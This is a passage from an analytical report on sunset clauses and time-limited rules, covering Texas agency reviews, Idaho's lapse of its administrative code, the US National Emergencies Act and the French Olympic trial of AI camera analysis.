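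The order did not end any rule by itself. Agencies first had to amend their own regulations, with a deadline of 30 September 2025. The chance to comment is better than a silent lapse, but with a one-year term, an agency that amended all its rules together would have to review them all in the same year. Australia staggered the expiry dates of its older instruments to avoid this. An agency with too few staff might extend most of its rules with little scrutiny, or let useful ones lapse because nobody had time to defend them.

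## Texas sunset reviews and the licensing of occupations

Texas spreads its sunset reviews over 12 years and assigns them to a permanent staff. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, created in 1977, has 134 agencies and other bodies on its schedule and expects to review about 22 of them every two years until 2037.

### How a review works

The commission has 12 members: five senators, five members of the House and two members of the public, who can't be lobbyists or work in a field regulated by an agency under review. It has about 30 staff, most of them policy analysts.

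A review takes almost two years. For agencies whose turn comes in 2027, it began in September 2025, when each agency had to submit a self-evaluation. The commission's staff spend three to eight months on each agency, checking its self-evaluation, interviewing people, studying performance data and inviting comments. Comments at this stage are confidential, and the staff don't share them even with the agency or the commission's members, so a plumber can criticize the board that controls his license. State law also lets the staff attend an agency's closed meetings and read its confidential files, including its lawyers' advice. Most members of Congress had far less access when they voted on Section 215.

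The staff first ask whether the state still needs the agency. They then work through a long list of other questions set by law, such as whether less restrictive methods would protect the public and how well the agency handles complaints. The list now includes how the agency uses artificial intelligence and oversees that use.

The staff publish a report with recommendations, and the commission holds a public hearing where the agency responds and anyone can testify. The members vote at another meeting, typically about a month later. They can order some management changes themselves, but only the legislature can change the law, so the rest of their recommendations go into a bill. If the bill fails, the agency has a year to close down and keeps its full powers until then.

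In the next cycle, the staff check whether agencies made the changes they were told to make. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025) covers 163 changes from the 2023 reviews. Agencies had finished 110 of them, started another 48 and completed parts of the remaining five. The State Auditor also tested 37 management changes that agencies said they had made and confirmed 33, so about one claim in nine was premature. The sample wasn't random, because the auditors chose changes that the commission had given a high or medium priority.

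Some changes are much harder to carry out than to pass. In 2023 the legislature closed the board that oversaw the donation of bodies to medical science and moved its work to the Funeral Service Commission. The commission reported that the board had lost access to a website with records from before 2021. The board had also stopped collecting fees that the budget for the move relied on.

### What the commission's figures measure

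The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes, and merged another 54 or moved their functions elsewhere. The commission puts savings and extra revenue since 1985 at $1.1 billion, or $17 for every dollar the state spent on it. It also says 80 per cent of its recommendations to the legislature have become law since 2001. All these figures come from the commission, which has an interest in showing that its reviews are worth the money.

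The savings are forecasts taken from fiscal notes, which estimate what a bill will cost or save, according to an earlier summary by the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission. A single estimate can make up most of the total. The commission expects the 2025 reviews to save a net $135 million over five years, with $151 million saved at the prison department and about $16 million in added costs at two other agencies. Almost all of the $151 million depends on prisons placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes sooner, and the saving will be smaller if they do so more slowly than planned. In the first two years, the commission expects the changes to cost the state $1.8 million.

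The same summary claimed $945.6 million for reviews from 1982 to 2013, against spending of $37.2 million, or about $25 for every dollar. The return has fallen since then, although the two figures start in different years. But the commission spent only about $1.2 million a year over that period. With 20 to 30 reviews every two years, each cost roughly $100,000, which a few real savings would cover. The savings don't show whether the reviews made Texans better off, since a cheaper agency may also protect people less well.

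The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. Mulverhill (2017), in *The Texas Sunset Review Process*, quotes the commission's deputy director, Jennifer Jones, and compares the figure with the roughly 20 per cent of all bills that pass. But legislators have a special reason to pass a sunset bill, because the agency may close without it. Ten of the commission's 12 members are legislators, who can drop a staff recommendation they expect to fail. And some recommendations are routine, such as rules on conflicts of interest that the commission applies to every agency. The figure shows that the legislature uses the reviews, but it is little evidence of how recommendations fare when powerful groups oppose them.

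Many of the reviews don't put the agency's existence at risk. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025), nine of the 12 bodies in that cycle, including four river authorities and the state ethics commission, were not subject to abolition. For these nine, the sunset process was in effect a review clause.

The legislature closed one of the other three, the Texas Lottery Commission. The staff had found it passive in critical functions, and the sunset commission ordered a second review of its leadership and of the courier companies that sell lottery tickets. Legislators let the agency's sunset bill fail and passed another bill that moved the lottery to the state's licensing department, banned the couriers and gave the lottery itself an expiry date in 2029. This looks like a real reassessment, though the agency's series of mistakes may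 have mattered as much as the scheduled review date.

The ethics commission's bill failed in the same session. Because that agency continues by default, it stayed open without the bill's changes, and its next review is 12 years away.

### Bills that have to pass

Because an agency can close if its sunset bill fails, these bills attract people who want something else from the legislature, whom a Texas Tribune analysis (2016) calls "hijackers". Some represent regulated industries that want an agency's powers changed in their favour. Oil and gas lobbyists, for example, fought a plan to move hearings away from the regulator where they had a lot of influence. Others attach bills that couldn't pass on their own, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. In 2009 the transport department's sunset bill failed because it had so many amendments, and the legislature needed a special session to keep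 the department open.

These complaints are old. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* quotes Libby Linebarger, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to end the process, as saying she "never saw so many alligator shoes and $600 suits" as at a sunset review.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Sunset Review* (2019) that must-pass bills have let special interests expand government. It wants to end the must-pass provision and have the commission concentrate on abolishing and merging agencies, leaving policy changes to ordinary committees.

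Jones answers that the legislature continues most agencies, so the improvements matter most. She says officials may already know about a problem but be unable to fix it without the attention a review brings. Texas wrote its alcohol laws, for example, in 1935, just after Prohibition, and they had changed little by the time of the 2018–19 review. That review led the legislature to cut the number of alcohol licenses and permits from 75 to 36. Outdated licensing rules rarely cause a crisis, so a harm-triggered review might never have reached them. Scheduled review was slow too, since Texas had been holding sunset reviews for four decades by then.

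Jones has the better argument about the purpose of reviews. Texas will not close its prisons, so a commission that could only recommend keeping or abolishing the prison department would have little useful advice to give. Lowi, too, wanted expiry dates to produce better laws rather than fewer agencies. But the critics are right that a deadline attracts lobbyists, as Kysar found with temporary tax breaks. A smaller remedy is to limit what legislators can add to sunset bills. TribTalk's *Don't let agency reform get derailed* (2015) describes a Senate rule that floor amendments to these bills must first come up in committee.

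Must-pass bills also put less pressure on legislators if everyone expects the agency to be saved anyway. Legislators regularly end their sessions with a "safety net" bill that saves agencies whose own bills have failed. In 2019 no such bill saved the Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners. Its sunset bill would have moved its work into the licensing department, which supporters said would be more efficient. The board took eight months to issue a license, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas plumbing code and oversight board set to expire*.

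Members of the plumbing industry objected to the merger. The two houses had passed different versions of the bill, and negotiators removed an amendment that would have delayed the move until 2021. The House then rejected the bill by 88 votes to 57, according to the Texas Tribune's *Safety is at risk* (2019). The board and the state's plumbing law were now due to expire on 1 September.

Ballotpedia's *Texas governor to extend plumbing oversight through executive authority* reports that some groups of plumbers asked for a special session. Governor Greg Abbott instead used his disaster powers to suspend the expiry until 31 May 2021. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Takes Action To Keep Texas State Board Of Plumbing Examiners* reproduces his order, in which he argued that Texas needed the board to rebuild after Hurricane Harvey and prepare for future disasters. The plumbers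 who opposed the merger defeated the bill and still kept their board, which is next due for review in 2033.

### Licenses that almost never end

An occupational license is the legal permission a person needs to do a certain job. Licensing directly affects nearly 30 per cent of American workers. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched four decades of state records and found only eight cases in which a state stopped requiring a license for an occupation.

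| Occupation | How the license ended | Attempts to restore it by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturopaths, Virginia | The state stopped licensing them in 1972, when it had four | A 2011 bill failed |
| Private investigators, Colorado | The state supreme court struck down the law in 1977 | Several failed; a voluntary license followed in 2011 |
| Watchmakers, Wisconsin | The state abolished the licensing board in 1979 | None reported |
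| Funeral directors, Colorado | The legislature repealed the requirement in 1981 after a sunset review | Frequent, but unsuccessful |
| Barbers, Alabama | The state dropped the requirement in 1983 | The state restored it in 2013 |
| Watchmakers, Minnesota | The state repealed the law in 1983, when fewer than 100 were left | None reported |
| Egg candlers, Colorado | The legislature ended the license after a 1994 sunset review | None |
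| Interior designers, Alabama | A state court struck down the law in 2004 | None reported |

Courts ended two of the eight licenses, and Thornton and Timmons link only two others to a sunset review. Several of the occupations were tiny or shrinking, including egg candlers, who check eggs by holding them to a light. This suggests a license is easiest to end when few people will defend it, though a state also has less reason to license a trade that has almost disappeared.

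State reviewers rarely recommended that a state stop licensing an occupation, and when they did, legislatures usually ignored them. Hawaii's auditor advised the state at least three times to stop regulating barbers and beauty workers, and each time the legislature voted to continue. In 1982, 1992 and 2012, reviewers in Maryland recommended that the state stop licensing foresters.

A legislature can have good reasons to reject such advice. In 2004, Colorado's reviewers suggested that the state stop regulating respiratory therapists, who treat patients with breathing problems, and legislators may reasonably have wanted to be more careful. Caution is a less plausible reason to keep regulating barbers. Judged by whether the outcome followed the evidence, these renewals look much more like rubber-stamping than the typical state review in Stephens's survey does.

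Thornton and Timmons mainly blame lobbying. Ending a license costs each practitioner a lot and benefits each customer only a little, so only the practitioners organize. The economist William White adds that practitioners can lose more from repeal than they gained from the original law. A new license normally exempts people already in the trade, so the number of competitors falls slowly and pay may take years to rise. When a license ends, newcomers can enter at once and pay may fall immediately. Licensing boards also tend to cover their costs from fees, so legislatures have little financial reason to close them.

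In 2013 the Indiana Senate passed a bill to end licensing for about 14 occupations over five years unless the legislature voted to keep it. The bill never got a hearing in the House. Licenses continue by default, so legislators must pass a law to make them expire automatically.

Texas has more recently reported a much larger total. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission says that its reviews in the two sessions before 2025 ended 68 types of license, registration and permit, including some for cemetery brokers and guard dog trainers. More than 100,000 businesses and individuals held them. This total isn't comparable with the count of eight, because it includes permits for businesses, and one occupation can have several types of license. But if even a tenth of the 68 were full occupational licenses, Texas would have ended almost as many in two sessions as Thornton and Timmons found had been ended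 in the whole country over 40 years.

Texas law may make this easier. Since 2013 the commission has had to consider whether a license serves a "meaningful, defined public interest", which the law limits to protection from "a present and recognizable harm", not a speculative one. This test is useful for a license that protects practitioners from competition but poor for slow harms, because the reviewers, though they meet on a fixed date, can count only harm that people can already recognize.

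### Reviewing a license before it exists

Some states also conduct a "sunrise review" of a proposed license before the legislature votes on it. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, analysed 494 of these reviews, conducted in 15 states between 1985 and 2017. About 80 per cent did not recommend a license, and 54 per cent found no need for any new regulation.

Legislatures declined to enact 189 of the 273 licenses that reviewers had not recommended, or 69 per cent. They enacted the other 84, on average eight years after the review. This is a much better record than the one for existing licenses, but it doesn't prove that the reviews stopped anything, because most bills fail anyway. If legislatures without sunrise reviews also turn down seven licensing proposals in ten, the reviews may have made no difference. The Institute for Justice itself says that somebody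 still needs to compare states with and without these reviews.

Reviewers do better before a license exists, and the default probably explains more of the difference than how organized the beneficiaries are. A proposed license doesn't take effect unless the legislature acts, and practitioners can go on working without it. Once a license is in force, they have a protected income to defend, and even an expiry date may not outweigh that. The beneficiaries were already organized when they sought licenses. Professional associations asked for at least 83 per cent of the sunrise reviews, consumer advocates asked for only 4 per cent, and some occupations applied as many as five times in the same state.

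A refusal isn't permanent; the average delay is eight years. A sunrise review can still be useful after a license has ended. Colorado's reviewers repeatedly advised against licensing funeral directors again, which gave legislators a reason to resist the industry's requests.

### Why Texas kept its reviews and other states dropped theirs

Some states gave up their sunset laws altogether. Thornton and Timmons report that many others made their reviews less frequent, mainly because of the time they took from legislators and staff. Texas has a permanent staff for this work, so its legislators can start from a finished report and a draft bill.

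Neither good staff nor independence can be the whole explanation. Reviewers in Hawaii and Maryland also did the work, and legislatures ignored them. Hawaii's auditor told legislators what they didn't want to hear, whereas most members of the Texas commission are legislators. This makes the Texas commission less independent but probably more effective, because the legislators who approve its recommendations can then argue for them in both houses.

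The plumbers' case gives some idea of how much organized opposition matters. The Texas commission had the same kind of staff and powers as in its other reviews, and the plumbers wanted only to keep their own board, yet the House rejected the bill. This is only one case, and the bill also lost votes because of the argument over timing. But it fits the pattern in Hawaii and suggests that Texas's 80 per cent success rate would be much lower if every recommendation threatened somebody's license.

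Savings probably also affect whether a sunset law survives. When Texas reviews its prisons or its transport department, one good recommendation can save enough to pay for many years of reviews. A licensing board funded by fees offers almost no savings, and the audit is wasted if the legislature will renew the board whatever the auditors find. A state that mostly reviews small licensing boards will therefore find its sunset law easy to cut when money is short.

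## Annual renewals in Idaho and under the US National Emergencies Act

Texas reviews an agency about once every 12 years, but until 2023 Idaho's legislature had to renew every state administrative rule every year. A 1990 law, reproduced in Justia's *Expiration of Administrative Rules* (2016), made each rule expire on 1 July unless legislators passed a statute to extend it. American presidents must also renew each national emergency once a year. Because both arrangements combine a short term with automatic lapse, they are among the strictest sunset clauses on paper.

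### One bill for the whole code

At the end of each session, Idaho's legislators extended all the rules together in a routine bill known as the "going-home" bill. According to the Idaho Governor's Office's *Idaho administrative rules republished* (2019), 2019 was the first year it did not pass, so legislators had renewed the code 28 times in a row.

By then the code had 736 chapters, 8,278 pages and at least 72,000 restrictions. Idaho's part-time legislature usually sits for 75 to 90 days. A member would have had to read 92 pages a day to finish the code in a 90-day session, on top of considering the budget and several hundred bills.

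Legislators did review new rules. *Taking the REINS of the Administrative State* (Adams and Frost, 2024) covers the sessions from 2010 to 2019, when agencies submitted an average of 192 sets of new or amended rules a year. The legislature rejected 5.2 per cent of them in whole or in part. Committees could also reject an existing rule at any time, but they rarely did. The code grew by 871 pages over the period and did not shrink in any year.

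Growth alone doesn't prove neglect, since Idaho was already one of the least regulated states. But the yearly vote was close to a formality for existing rules, because legislators had no practical way to consider them one by one and refusing the bill meant ending all of them.

### How the renewal failed in 2019

The bill failed because the House and Senate disagreed about how future rules should be approved. A new rule that charged no fee took effect unless both chambers rejected it, so either chamber could save a rule that the other disliked. The House wanted every new rule to need the approval of both. The Senate refused to take up a bill requiring this, so the House attached the proposal to the renewal bill, according to the Idaho Statesman's *Idaho Legislature* (2019).

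The Senate discarded the combined bill and unanimously passed a clean extension. On 11 April the House blocked it by sending it to a committee without discussion, and ended its session. The whole code was now due to lapse on 1 July.

One House Republican called this "a win for us". A Democrat, Ilana Rubel, complained that it wasted a month and a half of committee work on that year's new rules. Boise State Public Radio's *Sine Die* (2019) reported that state officials thought reissuing the code could cost nearly $400,000.

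Rather than call the legislature back, Governor Brad Little announced on 23 April that agencies would reissue most rules as temporary ones, which take effect before legislators review them. He would decide which rules to let lapse. "I did not ask for this and did not want this," he said in *Governor Little outlines process to keep administrative rules in effect* (Idaho Governor's Office, 2019).

The agencies sorted the whole code in four weeks, or about 26 chapters a day. They had a head start because in January Governor Little had ordered them to find two rules to cut or simplify for every new one. They also held more than 40 public meetings. On 21 May Little published a list of proposed cuts and gave the public three weeks to comment. He settled the list within eight days of the comment period closing. His office said that nearly all the comments asked for more cuts, but people who wanted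 to keep a rule may not have known it was at risk. The public had another 21 days to comment after the temporary rules were published, but by then the old text was about to expire.

### What Idaho cut

The governor's figures changed quickly during the year, and later accounts often mix them up.

| Date in 2019 | Status | Chapters | Pages cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Proposed | 139 to expire, 79 to lose some parts, 31 rewritten | Not given |
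| 19 June | Chosen for 1 July | 20% eliminated, another 20% simplified | 900 |
| 4 December | Total for the year | 75% of rules "cut or simplified" | 1,804 |

The first row comes from the Idaho Governor's Office's *Governor Little proposes to cut and simplify one-third of all rule chapters* (2019), the second from Little's *How Idaho ushered in the largest regulatory cuts in state history* (2019), and the third from the Idaho Governor's Office's *Idaho cuts and simplifies 75 percent of rules in one year* (2019). Even the December total was provisional, because the legislature still had to review the changes in 2020.

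The headline figure of 75 per cent includes any rule that an agency simplified. Idaho removed 1,804 pages, or 22 per cent of the code, about half of them after 1 July. The expiry therefore accounts for at most 900 pages, or 11 per cent of the code, and the January orders would probably have removed some of those anyway.

Counting chapters also exaggerates the change. The state's building safety division merged 16 chapters on logging safety into one, which eliminated 15 chapters but only 7,000 words, or about 14 pages at 500 words a page.

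Much of what disappeared was obsolete, including a 1961 rule that required the deputy state veterinarian to wear "neat, clean and correct clothing" and to be "alert, animated, agreeable". The law firm Holland & Hart (2019) listed 16 insurance rules that lapsed completely and concluded that this generally clarified the law without changing it, because most of them duplicated other rules or had been replaced by later laws. The state's plan, described in Adams's *Process to Reauthorize Rules Beyond July 1* (2019), kept rules on school immunization, food safety and newborn testing in full. In July, according to Ballotpedia's *Idaho legislature repeals entire regulatory code*, Little told agencies to remove duplication and leave policy changes to the legislature.

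Removing obsolete text is useful because people otherwise have to work out which rules still matter. The legislature had renewed the veterinarian's dress code 28 times, but the rule was removed once officials had to decide on each chapter separately.

### Who gained from the lapse

The House had wanted more power over rules but instead gave much of it to the governor. The Associated Press reported in *Idaho governor has unfettered chance to cut state rules* that he could now eliminate thousands of rules without public participation or legislative oversight. The Republican leader in the Senate worried that legislators were abdicating their authority. Davlin (2019), writing for Idaho's public television service, made the same criticism.

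Governor Little seems to have used this power cautiously. He invited comments and kept most of the code. But Idahoans had to rely on his restraint, and a governor who wanted to weaken a safeguard could have let it lapse without asking the legislature to repeal it.

In 2020 the legislature's committees spent weeks reviewing every reissued chapter, according to *Governor Little Processes Final Legislation* (2020), but the two chambers again adjourned without agreeing. This time the result depended on whether a rule charged a fee. The Idaho Administrative Bulletin of May 2020 explains that rules without fees became final because the chambers had not rejected them, while rules with fees became void because the chambers had not approved them. Little then reissued the fee rules as temporary ones. The committees had reviewed both kinds of rule, so the different outcomes came from the defaults, not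 from what the reviewers found.

### The slower reviews that followed

In January 2020 Little ordered his agencies to review about a fifth of their chapters of rules each year, a process he called "zero-based regulation". To keep a rule, an agency had to reissue it. The order spread out the reviews, as Australia did by staggering expiry dates, so that the public could comment meaningfully on each rule (Idaho Governor's Office, *Zero-Based Regulation*, 2020).

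The fullest account of the results is the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Beauty of Regulatory Sunsets* (2026). The institute campaigns against regulation, and the paper's author, Alex Adams, ran the process as the governor's budget chief. He reports that the code shrank by 2,176 pages between 2018 and 2020, and by another 1,059 in the first three years of rolling reviews. By 2024, it had shrunk by 38 per cent in total.

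Adams answers two objections to these figures. Idaho's statutes also became shorter between 2021 and 2023, so the state did not simply move its rules into them. References to outside documents fell from 512 to 398, so agencies did not hide rules that way either. He also compares Idaho with its six neighbours from 2020 to 2023. Five of them added pages and Montana cut 0.7 per cent. He puts Idaho's fall at 19.3 per cent, but the figures in his table give 16 per cent of the starting total. Idaho still cut much more than its neighbours, although this reflects the governor's campaign to cut rules as well as the review dates.

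Some of the changes since 2018 were more substantial than the removal of old insurance rules. Idaho's licensing agency cut its rules by 63 per cent, and Adams's examples of licensing changes include lower barriers to entering an occupation and more freedom to treat patients remotely. He doesn't say how much of this came from the first expiry and how much from later reviews. Page counts don't measure whether patients or workers ended up better off.

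The reviews favour less regulation. The governor set a target of cutting 20 per cent, and the agencies that did best could win a "Golden Scissors" trophy. If a proposed rule was stricter than those of comparable states, the agency had to justify the difference or adopt the weaker rule. Like the US banking regulators' reviews, this process could easily miss harm from rules that are too weak.

In 2023 the legislature abolished yearly expiry. Starting in July 2026, it must review each chapter once every eight years, after the agency reports on whether the rule is still necessary, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Periodic Review of Administrative Rules*. Ballotpedia's *Idaho lawmakers modify approach to review of administrative rules* (2023) calls this an "expiration cycle", but the statute does not make rules expire. According to the Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose*, an earlier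 bill that year would have made rules expire every eight years, but it did not pass.

Both chambers must now approve every new rule, according to the Idaho Legislative Services Office's *Administrative Rules Overview* (2023). This gave the House another change it had wanted in 2019.

Legislators could not use Idaho's earlier sunset clause carefully. The review clause that replaced it covers an eighth of the code each year, about 660 pages at the code's 2024 length, which committees could read. But nothing happens if they don't, so they can ignore the clause, as many federal agencies ignored Section 610.

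### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 dealt with emergencies that had no end date. In the early 1970s the United States was still formally in four of them, the oldest declared during the banking crisis of 1933. A Senate committee counted about 470 legal provisions that gave the government extra powers in an emergency. The Act ended the powers that rested on the old declarations and put new declarations on two schedules.

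Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it during the previous 90 days. The act does not require new evidence or anyone else's consent for this. It also requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to "consider a vote" on whether to end the emergency.

The oldest emergency still in force concerns Iran. President Carter declared it in November 1979, ten days after the seizure of American hostages in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties had continued the emergency 46 times by the end of 2025.

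About 50 emergencies were in force in 2026. Most of them support economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives presidents wide powers over foreign transactions once they have declared an emergency. A president may therefore have a good reason to renew an old emergency, because ending it could remove the legal basis for sanctions that are still useful. But "emergency" is a poor description of a policy that has outlasted seven presidents, and Congress could directly authorize sanctions that need to last for decades.

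Presidents sometimes end emergencies they no longer want. Barack Obama ended the national emergency on Burma in 2016, when he lifted sanctions after the country's political reforms. The annual renewal date helps a willing president drop an outdated power, but it does little to restrain one who wants to keep it.

### The six-monthly votes that Congress skipped

Congress was supposed to provide the outside check. With 50 emergencies in force, each chamber should consider ending one about 100 times a year, but neither held a floor vote on doing so until February 2019, more than 42 years after the act passed.

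An importer of Nicaraguan goods argued in court that the emergency behind President Reagan's trade embargo had ended because Congress had not held its six-monthly review. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987). The act lets members who want to end an emergency force a vote, but an emergency does not lapse because Congress fails to consider one. The six-monthly review is therefore only a review clause.

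The Supreme Court had already weakened the check in another way. The original act let both chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights without presenting the measure to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

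In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41 to do the same. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended the emergency. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

Congress has ended a national emergency by resolution once, for COVID-19 in April 2023. President Biden signed the resolution, but he had already planned to end the emergency that May. The case shows that the procedure works when the president agrees, though Congress needs it least in that situation.

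### Tariffs, the courts and proposals for reform

In 2025 Trump used the 1977 law to impose tariffs after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking, the trade deficit and other matters. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. The National Emergencies Act should have forced a House vote too, because it gives a committee 15 calendar days to report such a resolution. But in March the House had adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for this purpose.

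The House finally voted on the Canadian emergency in February 2026 and supported ending it by 219 to 211, far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

Nine days later the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 law does not authorize tariffs. The Court did not end the emergencies, so presidents could continue to renew them and use the law's other powers. The yearly renewals played no part in the result. The challengers won because the statute did not grant the power to impose tariffs, a question courts can decide without judging whether a real emergency exists.

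Reformers mostly want to change who has to act. The Trade Review Act, which Senators Maria Cantwell and Chuck Grassley introduced in April 2025, would end new tariffs after 60 days unless Congress approved them. The White House threatened to veto the bill. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee first introduced in 2019, would end emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them, and would require Congress to approve each yearly renewal.

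### Who renews, and what refusal costs

In Idaho, the executive branch wrote the rules and the legislature decided whether to renew them. This separation should have made refusal more likely, but the legislature had to decide on all the rules together. A member who objected to one chapter could not vote against it without also putting school immunization and food safety rules at risk. When the renewal bill did fail, the governor could limit the damage by reissuing the rules, but this also let him decide which ones survived.

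A president renews each emergency separately and can end one without affecting the others. Not renewing one is easy, but the president would lose the power that comes with it. Members of Congress have less reason to protect that power, but they need two thirds of both chambers to end an emergency against the president's wishes.

Yearly renewal helped little in either case. A longer interval made sense for Idaho, where legislators had far too much to read, but it would not help with national emergencies, which need someone other than the president to decide on renewal. If Congress had to renew all 50 or so emergencies every year, though, it would be tempted to put them into one routine bill, as Idaho did with its rules. Lee's bill reduces this risk by exempting emergencies that rely only on the 1977 law, but the president would then still decide whether to renew most of the existing ones,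 including Iran's.

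## Time-limited government permissions for AI in France, Utah and the Pentagon

Governments have also begun to put end dates on their rules for AI. The French parliament and Utah's AI office have let organizations use AI in ways that the law would otherwise restrict, but only for a fixed period, so the use must stop when the permission expires. The Pentagon put an end date on its policy for autonomous weapons, but that policy restrains the armed forces, so letting it expire would remove a safeguard.

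### Camera software at the Paris Olympics

France's law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed software to analyse live footage from security cameras and drones until 31 March 2025. Police and transport operators could use it only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that were at particular risk because of their size or circumstances. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) had upheld the trial, with reservations, two days earlier. (The Conseil can strike down parts of a bill before it becomes law.)

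The users tested the software on eight kinds of event, including people entering a forbidden area, abandoned bags and fires. When the software detected one, it alerted an operator, who looked at the footage and decided what to do. The software could not identify anyone. It has an obvious appeal for SNCF, the national railway, which has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

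The 2023 law also required an independent evaluation, which, according to a Senate report of April 2024, would not be "a simple procedural formality". The Comité d'évaluation published it in January 2025 as *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées*. The committee visited sites and collected figures from the four users: the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes.

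| Event | The committee's verdict | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area | Generally satisfactory | SNCF: 660 correct alerts, 233 false. RATP: 1,222 correct, 324 false |
| Moving in the wrong direction | Generally satisfactory | Paris police: 21 alerts, none false |
| Crowd density | Generally satisfactory | RATP: 305 correct, 41 false. Paris police: 401 alerts, 42 of them false |
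| Sudden crowd movement | Uncertain | Paris police: 2 alerts, none false. RATP: no alerts |
| Abandoned objects | Very uneven | SNCF: 206 correct alerts out of 629. RATP: 42 correct, 151 false |
| Firearms | Uneven, but better in later tests | Tested only in Cannes, where the software confused guns with prams and bag straps |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory | Paris police: 7 alerts, 3 false |
| A person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | In Cannes the software mistook the pavement for a person |

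The RATP figures come from the Olympics, the police figures come from the Paralympics, and the SNCF figures cover six events over 56 days. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers were not yet used to the software.

Many of the errors had simple causes. A person standing on a platform could appear to be on the track, because a camera turns three dimensions into two. The software mistook fountains at sunset for fires and station furniture for abandoned luggage, and it sometimes classified people who were sitting still, including homeless people, as objects. Correct alerts could also be useless. During the Olympics, the software reported 270 abandoned objects to SNCF, of which 168 were false alarms, 81 were cleaning equipment and 21 were relevant.

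The table also has little information about the events that the software missed, which were hard to measure because somebody would have had to watch all the footage to find them. A low number of false alarms doesn't always mean the software is good, either. RATP had no alerts for crowd movement during the Olympics because it had set the software to react only to very fast movement. Several users chose strict settings like this so that false alarms wouldn't distract their staff.

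### How useful was it?

The software led to very few interventions that would not have happened without it. The Paris police had one, when somebody entered a closed area at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing site. SNCF had three during the Olympics and one during the Paralympics. RATP received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics. Of these, 1,569 were correct and 14, or about one in 150, were worth passing to its control centre.

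At the Cannes film festival the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required an officer to go and look, and never dealt with the other 31 per cent. A system that raises more alarms than staff can check is a poor safeguard, and staff may also learn to ignore it.

The Comité d'évaluation nevertheless called the software's usefulness "limited but real". Counting interventions leaves out cases where an operator checked an alert and ruled out a danger. The Paris police, who used a broader measure, said that 55 of their alerts during the Paralympics had led the command room to take some action. RATP said it had halved the time between an alert and a response. Police officers had mixed opinions, and one told the committee during the Olympics that the software was "perhaps the future, not the present". Most of the staff at RATP and SNCF wanted to keep it.

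The Olympics were a bad place to test the camera software. France had filled the venues with police officers, soldiers and volunteers, who noticed most problems before the software could detect them. In one test, a camera covered a side entrance that police officers were already guarding. SNCF didn't use the software at the stations near the main stadium, because those stations had plenty of staff, or at stations where nobody could have responded in time. The software seems most useful on a large site with too few people to watch everything but enough to respond, such as the rowing site.

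Most tests also lasted only a few days. The software didn't learn from use, but its users moved cameras, adjusted settings and got better at working with the suppliers. In Cannes, gun detection improved between the spring festival and the Christmas market, where the software detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol. It also led to the city's only on-the-spot check, in which officers found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

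On civil liberties, the committee found no breach of the law and no sign of discrimination or misuse. It was less satisfied with the signs and notices informing the public about the cameras. It also repeated a warning from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, that trials should not be a way to get people used to intrusive surveillance.

The committee decided that the trial was too limited to show whether AI is worth using with security cameras in general. It considered the choice between ending the trial, extending it and making it permanent to be political and outside its remit. This restraint was probably correct, but it meant that Parliament, unlike legislators in Texas, received no recommendation.

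### One lapse and two extensions

The first extension failed on procedural grounds unrelated to the software. Parliament had added it to a transport security bill, the *Proposition de loi relative au renforcement de la sûreté dans les transports* (Assemblée nationale, 2025), whose final text was adopted on 18 March 2025, thirteen days before the trial was due to end. The trial expired on 31 March while the bill was still awaiting a decision from the Conseil constitutionnel. On 24 April the Conseil struck out the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalls in a submission on a later law. The president signed the rest of the bill four days later as *Loi no 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025* (Journal officiel, 2025).

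The rule behind this decision, which comes from Article 45 of the French constitution, makes it harder to extend an expiring power by attaching it to an unrelated bill, as supporters of Section 702 hoped to do with the American defence bill. But the rule can end good trials as easily as bad ones, and it doesn't require legislators to examine the evidence.

There was a reasonable case for extending the trial. A Sénat report in February 2025 found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the trial permanent or abandoning it. Its arguments for continuing included the users' unanimous support and the committee's findings on civil liberties. An Assemblée nationale report called the software interesting but said it was too early for a verdict.

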